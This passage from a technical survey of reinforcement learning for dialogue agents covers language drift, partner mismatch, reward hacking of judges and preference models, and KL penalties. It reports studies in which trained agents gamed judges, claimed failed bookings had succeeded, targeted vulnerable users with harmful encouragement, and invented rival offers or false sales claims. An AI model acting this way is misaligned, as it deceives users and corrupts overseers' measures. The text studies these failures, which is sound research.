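$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

the average distance, over prompts $x$, between what people would write and what the model writes. They prove that training on the correctness of the final answer alone sets no upper limit on this distance, whereas supervised training on a fixed dataset does. Their subject is the reasoning that a model writes before answering, which no counterpart has to understand. The result therefore bears more directly on two speakers who learn together than on one whose partner still expects English.

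They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Part of this follows from how drift is defined, as a distance from human language that grows without limit as the model stops producing things that people sometimes write. A buyer that always opened with the same flawless sentence would count as infinitely far from human language. Perplexity, which Lewis and colleagues used, has the same weakness. Most remedies for drift use prior knowledge of human language, which a later section covers.

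Models trained together can remain intelligible to people instead of developing a private code. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5 play the item-division game against a copy of itself. After each round of 500 games, they fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that had scored above average. Over ten rounds, the share of games ending in agreement rose from 6.8 to 96.4 per cent with its copy and from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent with people, and the average score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. Much of the improvement came from learning the rules, since the original model could rarely submit a proposal that matched its partner's. Dialogues became shorter and the vocabulary shrank, but people could still negotiate with the model.

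The incentives made a large difference. When both players received the sum of their scores, dialogues grew longer and the vocabulary did not shrink much. When each player received its own score minus the other's, the models learned to reach agreements with copies of themselves but did not improve against GPT-4.

In a run that began from games generated by GPT-4, a third round of training lowered the model's score with people from 5.8 to 3.6. Its score in self-play, against a copy of itself, fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, so self-play alone would not have revealed the failure.

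### Measuring what a learner owes to its partner

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, call the frozen-partner problem the static-counterpart mismatch. They define it as the average reward against the training partner minus the average reward against the partners met in use:

$$\Delta = J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{deploy}} = \mathrm{Cov}(R,\ 1 - \bar w).$$

Here $\bar w$ is the probability of the counterpart's replies in a dialogue under the new partners, divided by their probability under the old one. Suppose a frozen seller accepts 80 per cent of low openings and other sellers accept 20 per cent. A buyer that always opens low, with a reward of 0.9 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, averages 0.72 in training and 0.18 afterwards, a mismatch of 0.54. A dialogue that ends in acceptance is a quarter as likely with the new sellers, so $1 - \bar w$ is 0.75 for that dialogue. The covariance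 is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54, which equals the mismatch.

The identity holds for any policy, however it was produced. An untrained buyer that opened low would show the same gap, because the first seller was easier. A positive $\Delta$ therefore does not by itself show that training taught the policy to exploit its partner.

### Two roles with separate rewards

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning (IB-RL), trains both speakers in the same dialogues but updates them separately. Each role has its own network, reward, and optimiser. Training uses GRPO with four rollouts and compares each role only with its own results on the same scenario. Each update covers only the tokens that role wrote.

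Two further measures in the telesales experiment are meant to keep the pair stable. In 70 per cent of iterations, the current versions of both roles talk to each other. In the rest, one role talks to an earlier version of the other, drawn from saved checkpoints. The simulated customer also learns more slowly than the sales agent, updating half as often and at a tenth of the agent's learning rate.

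The researchers tested negotiation on Lewis and colleagues' item-division game. The trained models have 4 or 9 billion parameters. The one-sided baselines trained against either a frozen Qwen model of the same size or the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. IB-RL produces two agents because both sides learn. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test scenarios that ended in agreement.

| Policy | With training partner | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With GLM-5.2 | With own copy |
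|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, frozen Qwen partner | 86.5 | 52.3 | 43.1 | 17.9 |
| 9B, frozen Qwen partner | 89.7 | 59.6 | 79.4 | 56.3 |
| 9B, DeepSeek partner | 86.4 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 46.2 |
| 4B IB-RL, first agent | 51.7 | 72.3 | 65.7 | 64.4 |
| 9B IB-RL, first agent | 97.4 | 98.4 | 94.8 | 71.9 |
| 9B IB-RL, second agent | 97.4 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 70.6 |

With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the other speaker, the better of the two IB-RL agents scored 98.4 per cent, against 86.4 for the best one-sided baseline. The other IB-RL agent also beat the baseline, even though the baseline had the advantage of having trained with DeepSeek. The significance tests cover variation between scenarios but not between training runs, which might be larger.

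The evidence for the mismatch is less uniform than the paper suggests. The clearest drops, such as the fall from 86.5 to 17.9, occur when a policy moves from its training partner to a copy of itself. But a negotiator that never gives way can do well against partners who do and still deadlock with its own copy. The 9B IB-RL agents also drop on the same measure, from 97.4 to about 71. Wang and colleagues call this "co-adaptation" to the training partner, but treat the larger drops of the one-sided agents as evidence of mismatch. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with only a prompt and no training on the game, agreed with its own copy in 75.3 per cent of scenarios, so a figure near 71 is not alarming in itself.

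The average reward is the agreement rate multiplied by the share of available points the agent won in its deals, so a higher agreement rate does not always mean a higher reward. The 4B agent trained with the frozen Qwen partner closed many deals with that partner on poor terms, for an average of 0.23. With DeepSeek it closed far fewer deals on better terms, and averaged 0.24. The 9B agent trained with DeepSeek averaged 0.53 with DeepSeek and 0.52 with GLM-5.2, a partner it had not trained with. Of the four one-sided agents in the paper, only the 9B agent trained with the frozen Qwen partner shows a large mismatch under the paper's definition. Its average reward was 0.68 in training, but 0.29 with GLM-5.2 and 0.19 with DeepSeek.

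IB-RL still outperforms the baseline when the measure changes, but by a smaller margin. With DeepSeek, its two 9B agents averaged about 0.57, compared with 0.53 for the baseline. With GLM-5.2, they averaged 0.56 and 0.63, compared with 0.52.

### Selling cars by telephone

In the second task, a sales agent phones someone who has shown interest in a car and tries to get permission to add them on the messaging service WeChat. Training for both roles began with supervised learning on about 50,000 real Chinese sales calls. In the test, GPT-5.5 played the customer, using 500 profiles with three calls for each.

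IB-RL's 9B agent scored 89.6 per cent on Success@1, and the best one-sided agent scored 84.6. Success@1 counts a customer as won if at least one of the three calls succeeds, so it is higher than the success rate per call. That rate, calculated from these scores and the results for at least two and for all three successes, is about 59 per cent for IB-RL and 53 for the one-sided agent.

In training, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the calls and also played the customer for that best baseline. In IB-RL, DeepSeek's scores also determined what counted as a realistic customer. In the test, GPT-5.5 played the customer and checked the sales agent's claims for falsehoods.

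Two human annotators reviewed 200 calls, and each agreed with the recorded outcome in 92 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the simulated customers had consented in the calls recorded as ending in consent. It does not show that real customers would have consented, because the simulator follows a rubric that, for example, adds 0.05 to the customer's willingness for a direct answer and subtracts 0.12 when the agent keeps asking after a refusal.

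Higher sales sometimes came with more false claims. The 4B agent's rate of false claims rose from 10.3 per cent after supervised training to 28.6 per cent after IB-RL. Joint training is probably not the only cause, since the 4B agent trained with a frozen DeepSeek customer reached 25.5 per cent, although the one trained with a frozen Qwen customer stayed at 9.7. The 9B agent's rate rose from 2.5 per cent after supervised training to 8.5 after IB-RL, but this was lower than for either 9B agent trained with a single frozen customer. The audit instructions count a claim as false only if it contradicts a recorded fact about the car, so invented details that the record doesn't cover are not counted.

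### Which parts of IB-RL mattered

Giving both roles the same reward cut Success@1 from 89.6 to 38.0 per cent, below the 62.8 per cent that supervised training alone achieved. The two roles settled into conventions that raised their shared reward without making real sales.

Keeping the rewards separate but normalising them together gave 78.8 per cent. Normalising them together hurts because the two agents' rewards can differ widely. In the main run, the sales agent's rewards stayed around 0.3 while the customer's rose to about 0.85. If four sales rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 share a group with four customer rewards of 0.8, the mean is 0.55. Even the best sales call then has a negative advantage, so the update makes everything the sales agent said in it less likely.

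The researchers also removed the opponent pool and the staggered updates at the same time. The sales agent's reward began to fall after about 25 iterations, its messages turned into repetitive templates, and the team stopped the run at iteration 39 of 90. So the two measures together appear to prevent collapse, but this experiment does not show which of them is responsible.

A sales agent trained against three frozen customers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model) reached 64.2 per cent, barely above its supervised starting point and below both agents trained on a single customer (78.8 and 84.6). This result fits the paper's account less easily, because three customers should help if the trouble with a frozen partner is that there is only one. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the agent learned from the different customers interfered, and that a learner needs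 a partner who changes gradually. They did not test either idea directly. One way to do so would be to save the customers from an IB-RL run and train a new sales agent against them, once in their original order and once shuffled.

An agent can also specialise when its partner changes. During IB-RL training, the sales agent's success with a fixed supervised customer rose and then fell. The researchers take the fall as a sign that the agent was not memorising a fixed counterpart. It also means the agent got worse with an ordinary customer as it adapted to its current one, even though it ended up ahead with GPT-5.5.

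### Simulators that are too predictable

Researchers can still vary a frozen partner's behaviour by changing its temperature. A language model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Suppose a simulated seller has a 60 per cent chance of accepting an offer at temperature 1. If acceptance were a single choice, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would raise that chance to about 98 per cent.

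Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, compared these two temperatures. Their agents handle customer requests, such as changing an order, by editing a database. The reward depends on how close the final database is to the correct one, so an agent cannot earn it by sounding convincing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model against customers played by DeepSeek V3.2 at each temperature, then tested it with customers played by DeepSeek V3.2 and by GPT-4.1.

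The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training, and sooner. Its test results stayed high throughout with DeepSeek customers, but with GPT-4.1 customers its score on retail tasks peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 customers and eventually overtook the first agent.

Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and propose that the agent had found phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. They infer this from the curves and give no examples of such phrasings. The early learning may have been faster simply because a predictable customer adds less noise to the reward. The late drop with GPT-4.1 is harder to explain without overfitting, because the same agent was still doing well with DeepSeek.

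The finding also affects how to read the paper's main result, a 32B agent that completes 79.5 per cent of tasks on a customer-service benchmark. The agent trained at the safer temperature of 1, but the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, played the customer in both training and testing. GPT-4.1 played the customer for many of the competing systems.

Temperature varies what a simulator says but doesn't make it more like a person. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* points to sycophancy, where the simulated user agrees with the agent's mistakes, and proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that simulators grounded in human data react more realistically than language models told to play a role. It adds that shorter simulated exchanges give the simulator's errors less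 time to build up but limit how far ahead the agent can learn to plan.

A good enough simulator may not need to change. In *MIMESIS* (2026), replacing GPT-5.5 as the simulated user in training with a 9-billion-parameter model built for that role raised agents' average scores with all nine test users. The test users were all language models, and none had been used in training.

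## Rewards that can be earned without doing the task

A policy can learn the wrong behaviour even with a realistic counterpart and little gradient noise, because training increases whatever reward the program computes. Reward misspecification is a difference between the computed reward and the result the designers want. Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that earns the reward without producing that result.

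No program can directly compute whether a conversation went well, so designers base the reward on the outcome of the task, a grade from an LLM judge, the score of a model trained on people's preferences, or the user's reaction.

### Task outcomes

For the buyer in the running example, the simplest reward would be 1 for any agreement and 0 for none. The buyer can earn the 1 every time by immediately offering its whole budget of 50. This gives the seller the whole surplus, and under the original reward it would score no better than walking away.

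Rewarding a low price removes the incentive to surrender, but the reward doesn't depend on how the buyer got the price. Suppose the buyer falsely claims that another seller is asking 32 for the same item, and the claim raises the chance of a deal at 32 from 20 to 50 per cent. The average reward for opening low then rises from 0.18 to 0.45, well above the 0.27 for opening high, so training reinforces the lie.

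Lewis and colleagues' negotiator, trained with this kind of reward, learned to pretend to be interested in items it did not need. The telesales agents in *IB-RL* had a more elaborate reward, but some still made more false claims as their sales rose.

### LLM judges

A judge model can grade qualities that an outcome doesn't measure, such as tone and relevance, but its grades are limited by its instructions and ability. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. A judge compared each prediction with the real line and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in the real line. The policy and the judge both started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model.

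The second criterion counts the information in a reply and does not penalise extras, so a policy that can't tell what the person said can raise its score by saying more. The trained policy wrote very long replies, confirmed details that nobody had questioned, asked needless clarifying questions, and repeated recent lines word for word. It also used parentheses to include several possible replies at once.

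The reward rose steadily to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 when the policy could reason before answering. The average log-probability of the real lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. As described earlier, this measure also falls when a policy merely becomes less varied. But two annotators also compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones. The judge-trained models won none of these comparisons, while the untrained model won 36.5 per cent and a model with supervised training won 47.25 per cent.

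Before training, the researchers checked the judging criteria against human scores. On 50 examples, scores from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 correlated above 0.5 with the human scores, and the small judge's scores correlated similarly with Claude's. Despite this agreement on ordinary replies, training produced unusual replies that exploited the small judge. The exploits worked less well on Claude, but the team did not train a policy against it, so it is unknown how long its scores would have stayed reliable.

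Another version of the experiment dropped the judge and rewarded reasoning that made the real line more probable. That model won 49.75 per cent of comparisons, about the same as supervised training. This suits a user simulator, which is meant to resemble people, but it does not reward a negotiator for bargaining better than the people in its data.

### A detector that goes out of date

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user for conversations with an AI assistant. They rewarded it for conveying everything in its assigned task, for ending at the right time and for sounding natural. A failed quality check reduced the whole reward to zero.

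The researchers expected the simulator to earn the first reward easily by paraphrasing its whole assignment, so they gave it only an abstract version and kept the detailed checklist for the judge. To reward naturalness, they trained a small classifier to distinguish real users' messages from simulated ones, and rewarded the simulator when its messages were classified as real. When the classifier was kept fixed, the simulator maximised this reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns.

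The researchers then retrained the classifier every 25 steps on new conversations from the simulator, mixed with older ones. They also tried two LLM judges. For the final test they used three detectors: one trained on the simulator in question, one trained on many simulators, and Pangram, a general AI-text detector. The first three columns give the average "human" score out of 100. The last column gives the percentage of conversations that scored at least 50 with one or more detectors.

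| Naturalness reward | Specific detector | General detector | Pangram | Passed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| RL, no naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0 |
| RL, fixed classifier | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| RL, judge rates from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| RL, judge compares with real user | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 24.5 |
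| RL, retrained classifier | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8 |

Naturalness rewards from the fixed classifier and both judges made the simulator less natural than no naturalness reward did. Retraining the classifier avoided this. Gul and colleagues conclude that their method improved the simulator's grasp of the task without making it less natural, but this conclusion depends on the lenient rule in the last column. Two of the three detectors recognised the final simulator more easily than its supervised starting point.

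### Preference models

A preference model learns from examples instead of written criteria. People compare two replies to the same message, and the model learns a score $r$ for each reply so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Because each comparison concerns one conversation, the score cannot register that the agent starts nearly every conversation in the same way.

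In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling agent on a model of psychologists' preferences and a story writer on a model of readers' preferences. They also tested the counsellor on an outside benchmark, MindEval, in which one language model plays the patient and another grades the counsellor from 1 to 6.

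The preference score kept rising over 200 steps, while the benchmark grade peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last 50 steps. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. The story writer came to put the word "galactic" in almost every story. The share of its reasoning that named the online forum behind the prompts also rose, from 1 to 59 per cent, although the preference model never scored the reasoning.

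The researchers' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties while training continues. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for faults in the replies that the preference model favoured. If it finds the same fault in replies to at least two different prompts, it can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

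$$r = r_{\text{preference}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered}).$$

A penalty leaves the list when no reply in a step triggers it. Over the counselling run, 20 penalties were added to the list, for faults such as asking several questions at once, offering the patient a menu of options, or explaining the science behind an exercise without being asked. The policy trained without penalties showed at least one of these faults in more than 90 per cent of its replies and averaged more than four per reply. The policy trained with penalties averaged fewer than two.

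The counsellor trained with Dynalize peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 at the end, and two other LLM judges also preferred it. It finished 0.45 ahead of the ordinary run, but stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have closed 0.30 of that gap. About half the lead comes from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which resembles the penalties because it rewards natural, unformulaic language. The comparison used only one run of each method and no human graders.

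Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer conversations would limit the exploits, since a preference model given the whole history could score a repeated "Okay" lower. They had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and averaged the scores. Without penalties, the benchmark grade again rose and then fell. Some of the 13 penalties in the multi-turn run with Dynalize matched those from the single-turn run, including penalties for stacked questions and menus of options. Others were for habits that suit a longer exchange, such as retelling the conversation so far or ending with a formulaic closing question. The overlap is not surprising, because the reward still graded each reply separately and never the result of the conversation.

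### User feedback, manipulation and deception

Users can judge whether a conversation pleased them, but they may not see what the agent did or know how its advice will turn out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored the consequences with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with prior safety training, on conversations that the users had marked with a thumbs up or down. They used KTO, which learns from replies labelled good or bad without needing paired replies.

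In one environment, the agent tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if it had not tried to book, or talk the user out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. In another environment, users wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, and the agent learned to give it.

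The researchers then made only some users respond well to harmful encouragement. The background text described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were 2 per cent of the total, the agent learned to encourage these users harmfully while treating the others properly. A policy can behave differently with the two groups because the description puts them in different states. Such targeting is hard to detect because a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 per cent chance of containing no vulnerable users.

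Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harm, but it improved the agent's results on safety tests. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though in some settings the agent learned subtler manipulation instead. These experiments show that feedback can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often feedback from real users would do so, because the same Llama model played most of the users, the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable, and the conversations lasted one or two turns.

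Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, studied longer dialogues and asked whether a reward could train deception away. In their main task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The researchers measure deception by its effect on the listener. Let $\phi$ be the true features of the house, written as zeros and ones, and let $b_t$ be the buyer's beliefs after $t$ of the seller's $n$ messages, as estimated by another language model. Belief misalignment is

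$$D = \frac{1}{n}\big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\big),$$

the growth in the buyer's total error per message. Suppose the house has no garage, and four messages that hint at ample parking raise the buyer's belief in one from 50 to 90 per cent. The error grows from 0.5 to 0.9, so $D$ is 0.1, even if no sentence was false.

This measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of 60 dialogues, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive statements. However, if the same seller also raises the buyer's belief in a true feature from 50 to 90 per cent, the two changes cancel and $D$ is zero. A seller trained on this measure could therefore offset a lie by also telling the buyer something true.

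Across four tasks, a judge marked about 26 per cent of turns as deceptive when the prompts did not ask for deceit. Instruction tuning, the usual training to follow requests, had mixed effects. On a version of the measure scaled from 0 to 1, it raised the misalignment of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.20 to 0.67 when selling houses, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 when giving nutrition advice. Explicitly telling that model to be truthful did not make it sell houses more honestly, and it scored 0.75.

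The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the house seller:

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| PPO, for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO with a penalty for misalignment reduced misalignment by 77.6 per cent compared with the instruction-tuned model, but its task reward was lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. Greater honesty may not explain the lower reward, because a seller trained only for task reward did no better. That seller was also barely more misleading than before training, so the experiment gives little evidence that training for task reward leads to deception. It shows that a penalty can reduce misalignment, although the reward and the final test used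 the same measure of misalignment. Supervised training on filtered dialogues reduced misalignment by less, without harming task performance.

### Why exploitation can look like stable training

Random error in a judge's scores slows learning, but an error the policy can exploit changes what it learns. If random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 enters the buyer's reward, the buyer needs about 314 dialogues instead of 136 to tell its two openings apart, but with enough data it still finds the better one. Now suppose the judge has no random error but adds 0.1 whenever the buyer writes long messages, which it does half the time. The gradient towards long messages is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, slightly stronger than the gradient of 0.0225 towards the better opening, so more data only makes the policy more certain to write long messages.

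Exploits are often easier to learn than the task because they earn reward more reliably. With a reward of 1 for any agreement, the high opening earns 0.9 on average and the low one 0.2, and the buyer can tell them apart after about four dialogues. Once it offers 50 every time, all its dialogues earn 1, so the reward curve is flat and free of noise, and GRPO has nothing more to learn from. In the work of Gandhi and colleagues and of Baldo and colleagues, rewards also rose steadily while quality fell, and only an outside measure revealed the decline.

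Fixing one exploit can also lead the policy to another. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, but the policy found others. In the story-writing run with Dynalize, a penalty for excessive length was added to the list at step 25, later removed, and had to be added again at step 45. Each change to the list also changes the reward during training, so the policy has to adapt to the change, much as it would to a seller that is also learning. The runs with Dynalize did not collapse, however.

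Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the preference model. They added about 15,000 new comparisons to the original 30,000, each pairing a good reply with one that showed a known fault, and used the resulting model to train a new policy. The policy's benchmark grade again rose and then fell. The preference model's accuracy on test comparisons had barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, so this standard check is a poor measure of how easily a policy can exploit a preference model.

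The researchers describe the exploits of the repaired model as mostly new, but at least six of the 15 closely resemble old ones, including stacked questions and needless restatement. One clearly new exploit is replying with only a word or two, such as "Night." Many of the original faults involved saying too much, so the new comparisons may have taught the preference model to favour brevity. The penalties active in that run could have had the same effect.

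### REPO: a main signal with bounded corrections

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, combined several rewards for an agent that telephones hotels on behalf of Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, and asks them to lower their room prices. Each request has a target price and a higher price that the platform would still accept. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title, with a field test. The method, Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), computes the reward for a reply in four steps:

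1. A preference model scores the reply. It learned from 6,632 comparisons, many of them by language experts and experienced negotiators, and supplies the main signal.
2. An LLM judge starts at zero and deducts points. Ignoring an upset hotel manager costs 5, offering more than the acceptable price costs 20, and treating silence as consent costs 30. If an earlier turn already broke a rule, the judge returns zero for the new reply.
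3. Simple programs check for faults such as mixed languages, leaked reasoning, repeated scripts and internal terms like "work-order".
4. The training program adds the results of steps 2 and 3, limits the sum $E$ to between −100 and 100, and uses it to scale the preference score:

$$R = R_{\text{preference}}\left(1 \pm \frac{E}{100}\right).$$

The sign is plus when the preference score is positive and minus when it is negative, so a deduction always lowers the reward. A reply with a preference score of 2 that treats silence as consent gets 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. A reply with a score of −2 and the same fault gets −2 × 1.3 = −2.6. The first version of the paper printed only the plus sign, so breaking the rule would have raised the second reply's reward from −2 to −1.4.

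With this limit, the corrections can at most cancel the preference score or double it. This protects the policy from a faulty judge, but some replies that exploit the preference model can still earn more than correct ones. For example, if a persuasive reply scores 2 but treats silence as consent, its score is multiplied by 0.7, and the resulting 1.4 still beats a correct reply that scores 1. The outcome also depends on where zero lies on the preference scale, which is arbitrary because comparisons between replies determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged, but the persuasive reply would then get 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 and lose to the correct one at 6. Dynalize avoids this dependence on the zero point because it subtracts its penalties.

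The policy then learns through a critic, as in PPO, but without a KL penalty. Zhuang and colleagues rely on the small number of trainable parameters to keep updates stable. When the team sees a new fault in use, it edits the judge's instructions or adds a check, then continues training. It did this, for example, when the agent handled only one of several price requests in a call.

Three experts jointly rated each system on 30 real conversations. REPO averaged 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for GRPO, 3.80 for a method trained directly on the preference data, and 3.43 for the untrained model. Plain PPO did worse than the untrained model. REPO gave at least one excellent response in 20 conversations and GRPO in 13. This difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12 if the two sets are treated as independent).

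The experts also examined 45 conversations in which an earlier model had failed. REPO fixed 34 without introducing any new problem, and GRPO fixed 20. This difference is harder to attribute to chance. But the test cases and some of the judge's instructions came from failures in use, so the test may favour the kinds of fault the team had already patched. GRPO also had a poor baseline because it worked with groups of only three replies. No comparison system used the judge without the rule checks, or the rule checks without the judge, so the results do not show which correction mattered.

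The field test covered 9,653 real conversations. REPO won agreement on 25.26 per cent of price requests, compared with 19.32 per cent for the system already in use, and 58.86 per cent of hotels replied to its opening message, up from 46.72 per cent. Both differences are statistically significant and are good evidence that the new agent outperformed the old one with real hotels. But the old one was an earlier, intent-driven kind of system, and Zeng and colleagues did not field-test the other trained models, which had failed to meet the platform's requirements for stability and compliance. The gain may therefore come more from the language model than from REPO's reward.

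The success rate also counts agreements that rest on invented claims. Under its instructions, the agent must not invent facts and knows only the target price and the current price. Yet in one dialogue that the paper presents as better than the human-written answer, the agent tells an e-sports hotel that several similar hotels nearby have already cut their prices. The agent had no way of knowing whether this was true. A preferred reply in the training data makes a similar claim about nearby hotels, and the judge's published instructions contain no deduction for such claims.

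## How prior knowledge enters the learning problem

A buyer that starts with random weights has to learn from its rewards that an offer contains a price and that a question calls for an answer. People already know these things, and designers can build such knowledge into training. A prior makes some behaviour more probable than other behaviour before the first reward arrives. It can act in six places:

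| Where the prior acts | Problem it reduces | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Early dialogues that all fail and teach nothing | Habits of the people in the examples |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | Language drift and loss of variety | Resistance to good new moves as well as bad ones |
| Permitted actions | Noise from choices that don't affect the outcome | No access to moves missing from the list |
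| Reward | Long delay between a move and its result | Possibly a different best policy |
| State description | Too few dialogues per situation to compare moves | Blindness to the details left out |
| Simulated counterpart | A partner whose behaviour changes during training | Skills that suit that partner only |

NJFun, a telephone system from 2000, used two forms of prior knowledge, a simplified state and a short list of actions. It could not learn to take any action that its designers had left off that list.

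### What a KL penalty does to the best policy

The KL penalty is the easiest prior to analyse, because a formula gives the policy it favours. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy and $r(x)$ the reward for a message $x$. Training with the penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right],$$

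where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Now define a new policy,

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

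The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose the buyer can make a reasoned counter-offer, make a firm low offer, or invent a rival offer from another seller. The reward depends only on price, so lying earns the highest reward. The last two columns show the best policy for two values of $\beta$, in rounded percentages.

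| Move | Prior probability | Reward | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned counter-offer | 0.70 | 0.2 | 52% | 1% |
| Firm low offer | 0.25 | 0.5 | 34% | 8% |
| Invented rival offer | 0.05 | 0.9 | 15% | 91% |

The lie becomes the most probable move once the penalty's weight, $\beta$, falls below about 0.25. The penalty therefore limits exploitation only while $\beta$ is large relative to the differences in reward. Its effect depends on the ratio $r/\beta$, so multiplying every reward by 5 has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1. A published value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

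The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a move is a lie or a good idea, so an honest move with the same prior and reward would get the same 15 per cent.

A move with a prior probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever its reward. If the reference policy never invented a rival offer, the firm offer would have a probability of 88 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$. But the same rule also excludes any good move that the reference policy never makes. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly 0, but a move with a probability of one in a million would be sampled so rarely that training would be unlikely to discover its reward.

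In practice, a KL penalty may add little benefit over stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports experiments in which policies trained with an explicit penalty earned more of the computed reward at a given distance from the reference policy, but did no better at producing the result the designers wanted.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities given evidence. The reference policy is the prior, and the evidence is the assumption that the message is optimal under the reward.

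In the buyer example, subtracting 0.9 from every reward makes the highest reward 0 and leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. We can then treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a move counts as optimal. At $\beta = 0.5$ this is 0.25 for the reasoned offer, 0.45 for the firm offer and 1 for the lie. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives the same 52, 34 and 15 per cent as before. The lie is about 4 times as likely as the reasoned offer to count as optimal at $\beta = 0.5$, and about 1,100 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$, so a small $\beta$ amounts to great confidence in the reward.

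On this reading, training approximates the updated distribution as closely as the network allows. A policy can therefore fail because the designers specified the wrong target or because training did not reach it. A buyer that lies 91 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ has reached its target, so a better optimiser would not help.

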